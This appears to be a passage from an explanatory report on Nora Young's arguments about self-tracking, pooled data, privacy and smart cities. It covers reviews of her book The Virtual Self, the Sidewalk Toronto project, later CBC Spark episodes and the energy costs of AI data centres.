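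Franklin also chose what to count and kept the notebook himself, whereas the maker of a free running app usually decides what to measure and stores the results. Young saw the problem with letting a company choose what to record. She told Alang that Facebook encourages people to say they are the sum of the books they like, the shows they watch and the school they went to. She had tried tracking herself and found it hard to keep up, since "detail is not my strong suit". She expected software to automate more of the work, but told *Maclean's* that this had a drawback, because people think about their lives when they have to choose what to record.

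### What the pooled data could do

Young's hopes lay in combining many people's data. Cities had always planned with information that was scarce or slow to change, such as a census. Phones could show where people were now, which Sandy Pentland, a researcher at MIT, called "dynamic demographics". If a transit agency saw from phone counts that a new office park had overcrowded a bus route, it could add buses on Monday and check by Friday whether the crowding had eased. Young called this a feedback loop between the physical world and its digital record.

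She thought such planning could respect privacy because "we only need to know what people are doing", not what any one person is doing. Planners do need only the totals, but somebody has to collect the individual records first. Removing the names may not protect people either, as Young acknowledged when she said that researchers had identified people in supposedly anonymous data. For example, if a planner divides a city of a million people into 1,000 zones and records only the zones where each person sleeps and works, there are a million possible combinations, or one for every resident on average. People cluster, so some combinations would cover hundreds of them, but many would match only one person.

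She therefore attached a condition to the data's power, which the publisher's summary of *The Virtual Self* (2012) on NetGalley describes as available "if we wrestle now with issues like privacy and data control". Young wanted people to argue about the rules early, choose their tools with care and become "data activists" who claim their data and press for its use in the public interest, but she did not ask them to stop sharing until the rules were finished. She described the alternative as "control, surveillance, and profit" in a passage that the organisers of a Third Tuesday book event quoted.

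### What the reviewers thought

The warmest review was *Auto-Reportage and the Enlightened User* (2012), by the legal scholar Ian Kerr in the online journal Jotwell. He told academics not to be put off by the informal style or the shortage of footnotes, and called the book meticulous and authoritative. He thought its main value for lawyers was Young's account of why people share. Courts were increasingly inclined to treat people who post about themselves as having given up some privacy. But if people post to understand themselves among other people, as Young argued, they can share a running route with friends and still reasonably expect an insurer not to use it. Kerr conceded that specialists would already know many of the issues.

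Hansen (2012), in *Digital and Disembodied*, a review for the *Literary Review of Canada*, placed the book between the views of the writer Clay Shirky, who saw digital culture as a chance for people to collaborate, and the technologist Jaron Lanier, who saw it as a threat. Young's argument allows for both views, since she thought the same data could be used either way. She also shared the worry about disembodiment in Hansen's title. She had practised yoga for two decades and told Alang that "the digital has a way of taking us out of the body". She ended the book by urging readers to bring their digital selves back to the physical world.

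The harshest review appeared in *The Peak*, the student newspaper at Simon Fraser University. Miller (2012), in *The Virtual Self leaves us wondering*, complained that Young repeated herself, cited few sources and raised questions about consequences without answering them. The complaint about sources is fair, and even Kerr noticed the missing footnotes. But Miller lost interest a little over halfway through and never finished the book. This weakens the complaint about unanswered questions, because Young put most of her proposals near the end, including her discussion of the contracts people accept when they sign up for online services.

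Writing in the *Winnipeg Free Press*, Stimpson (2012) raised a more serious objection in *Web watchers gather more and more information about us*. He found the book thoughtful but its optimism unfounded, since data activists would face "very rich and powerful interests" and rules are hard to enforce online. Young had a partial answer. By Kerr's account, she wanted new laws to limit what companies can do through standard-form contracts, which users must accept whole or refuse. Such a law would protect even people who never read the terms, but Stimpson's doubt also applies to getting it passed over the companies' opposition.

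Young kept making the case in talks. Trainor (2013), in *ReDefiningTO*, listed her among past speakers at CreativeMornings in Toronto, so she gave her lecture there before the end of February 2013. CreativeMornings lists open data among the lecture's topics. Open data usually means records that governments publish for anyone to use, which help citizens see what the state is doing, while tracking lets institutions watch citizens. The two can conflict, because a city that publishes every bicycle-share trip also publishes some riders' routes home. The sources found for this report do not describe how Young dealt with that conflict.

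### A city with room for surprise

On 7 June 2014, Young opened the From Now conference in Vancouver with a keynote called "Design for the Internet of Things: An Urban Utopian Fantasy". The fullest account is BetaKit's *At Vancouver's From Now Conference, CBC's Nora Young Urges Crowd to Evolve*, but its writer often mixed personal comment with paraphrase, so the phrases in quotation marks are the safest guide to Young's own view.

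Most plans for connected cities promised efficiency. Young asked "does it all have to be known?" and said that digital cities need a place for the "unstructured, unplanned, discoverable". She gave the example of Hello Lamp Post, a project in Bristol, England, that let people exchange text messages with street furniture. She wanted cities to differ online as they do on the ground, and asked how Toronto and Vancouver differed digitally. She also spoke of a "data commons", data that a community holds and governs together.

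Young cried as she told the audience about a friend's recent suicide. She said a city could be a place of "accidental sharing" and unexpected connections, and that it should encourage empathy. This was a much larger demand than better bus service, and harder to test, because counting how often people use a talking lamp post doesn't measure whether anyone felt less alone.

Another example from her talk shows how hard her condition is to meet. According to a report in Vancouver Is Awesome (2014), she described streetlights that tweet and a public restroom that can show people whether they are pregnant or sick as they wash their hands. Whoever runs the restroom could also see those results. In an interview with Vancouver Is Awesome before the conference, she said she had "chosen to give myself over to optimism", at least for the event.

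### Sidewalk Toronto and the years after

Her own city, Toronto, soon became a test case when Sidewalk Labs, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, planned a district full of sensors on the waterfront. In *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable*, Botero Arcila (2025) describes the district as the largest smart-city project planned in North America or Europe, and the most notable failure of its kind.

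Ann Cavoukian, formerly Ontario's privacy commissioner, joined the project as a consultant to build in privacy from the start. The Intercept (2018) reported that she was first told all residents' data would be deleted and made unidentifiable. She resigned after learning that third parties could get identifiable information. She wrote that she had imagined "a Smart City of Privacy, as opposed to a Smart City of Surveillance". Sidewalk Labs also proposed an Urban Data Trust to oversee the collection and sharing of data from the district. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, used the proposal to show how difficult it is to govern shared data when many parties have an interest in it. The trust resembled Young's data commons, but Sidewalk Labs, which wanted to build the district, had drafted the rules.

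The project's collapse after two and a half years of controversy weakens Stimpson's objection a little, because residents and privacy experts opposed one of the world's richest companies and the company left. Protest about data wasn't the only cause, since people also objected to secret financial commitments. Toronto avoided a privately run sensor district but did not get the responsive, publicly governed one that Young had hoped for.

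Companies meanwhile came to hold most of the data that people produce, as Young had half expected. In 2012 she told Edify, an Edmonton magazine, that Facebook and Google would "like to be the home for people's virtual selves". She thought they would also have to be "the trusted keeper" of the data, which implies that a company that abused it would lose its users. The risk of losing users restrains companies only if people think about what companies do with their data. For *Sharing Is Caring*, Lupton (2021) interviewed Australians who had tracked themselves for a long time. Most had not considered that third parties might pass their information around for commercial purposes. Interviews in one country can't show how common this is, but these committed trackers had more reason than most people to wonder about it.

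Young became more worried but remained hopeful. According to the abstract for a March 2017 keynote, McMaster University's *The Computable Self and the Politics of Data* (2017), pooled data can still lead to "smarter, more sustainable cities" and better health care. But the abstract adds bias and the targeting of vulnerable people to the risks, and includes a warning that data already affects credit ratings and which jobs people are considered for. People can suffer these harms without ever choosing to track anything, so choosing apps carefully does little to protect them.

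A conference in 2022 used her line about "lawyers, governments, and privacy scholars", which continues with a call for "a new world of Data Activists". "Data Map" and "Data Activists" are terms from her 2012 book, and the organisers may have taken the passage from there, so it isn't good evidence that she still held her old view. Young's website describes the book as about "the data revolution" and does not revise its argument. She doesn't appear to have said publicly whether her hopes for shared data came true. On the evidence, she was right that the data would be useful but too hopeful about who would control it.

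### What numbers leave out

Young's second worry about data would remain even if citizens controlled all of it. She told Edify that people were "drunk on numbers", and worried that businesses would neglect quality and users' experience because both are hard to measure. For example, a hospital that ranks its nurses by patients seen per hour will favour nurses who hurry over those who notice that a patient is frightened.

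*Spark* returned to this in May 2024 with "Success, optimization, and the relentless drive toward productivity". In its listing, CBC asked what becomes of "success that can't be reduced to data" when people track and optimise everything else. The wording is the programme's, but Young had raised a very similar question twelve years earlier. The best reply is that people also neglect things because nobody has counted them. A transit agency may ignore how long wheelchair users wait for an accessible bus until someone measures it. Young could accept this, since in the book she asked readers to be more critical about what their tools measure, not to stop measuring.

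The ten episodes of *Being Human Now*, which CBC ran weekly from late June to the end of August 2024, cover more than measurement. The episode on creativity covered whether AI can be creative by itself and how human artists can reach people through systems run by algorithms, and the one on intimacy covered whether attachment to a chatbot is healthy. CBC described death as "still a largely analog experience" and promised to look at the uses and limits of technology at the end of life and afterwards. The wellness episode was about mental health videos on social media, which might reduce stigma or encourage people to misdiagnose themselves.

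Most of these raise the question of what purpose a human activity serves if software can record, imitate or speed it up. CBC came closest to asking this directly in the episode on memory, when it asked what "fragile, fallible human memory" is good for when devices keep accurate records. One answer is that remembering does more than store facts. A widow who retells the story of her wedding is keeping a relationship alive, and a perfect video of the day can help her but can't replace the retelling. The wellness episode fits less well because its question is mostly factual. The same wellness video might send one viewer to a doctor and persuade another that she has a disorder she doesn't have, and only research could show which happens more often.

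Young told Alang in 2012 that the self is "created in a community with other people" and is too fluid for a fixed online profile to capture. That explains why she might care about belonging and intimacy as much as privacy, though she said it long before people had chatbots for company.

### Climate and energy

Young's recorded remarks on the environment are brief and mostly hopeful. In 2012 she listed "more sustainable communities" among the things pooled data could help build. Before the Vancouver keynote, she said she hoped people would come to see the city as an organism and plan it with "lessons from nature".

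The *Spark* episode "Building more responsive, AI-driven infrastructure" (5 April 2024) covered both the hopes for AI and its costs. In the listing, CBC observed that most people think about infrastructure only when the power fails or the roads flood, and asked how to rethink it in the face of both climate change and "the increasing energy demands of our digital tech". AI, the proposed remedy, is therefore also part of the problem. In November 2023, Alexandra Mallett, who teaches sustainable energy policy at Carleton University, was a guest on an episode about the 20th-century technology that still powers the modern world.

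Suppose a city uses 1,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, and AI that manages its buildings and grid saves 3% of that, or 30 gigawatt-hours. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours, so about 29 such cities would have to make the same saving to offset it. This comparison understates AI's benefits a little, because one data centre can serve far more than 29 cities, and because a warning that a road is about to flood is valuable even if it saves no power. But most data centres are used very little for managing buildings or grids.

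Demand has grown quickly since that episode. CBC's *The true cost of AI data centres* (2026), an episode of the daily news podcast *Front Burner* with a different host, reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta planned to spend more than $600 billion on expansion in 2026. Work on Canada's largest data centre was due to start outside Regina that spring, and communities near such projects had begun to ask what they were giving up.
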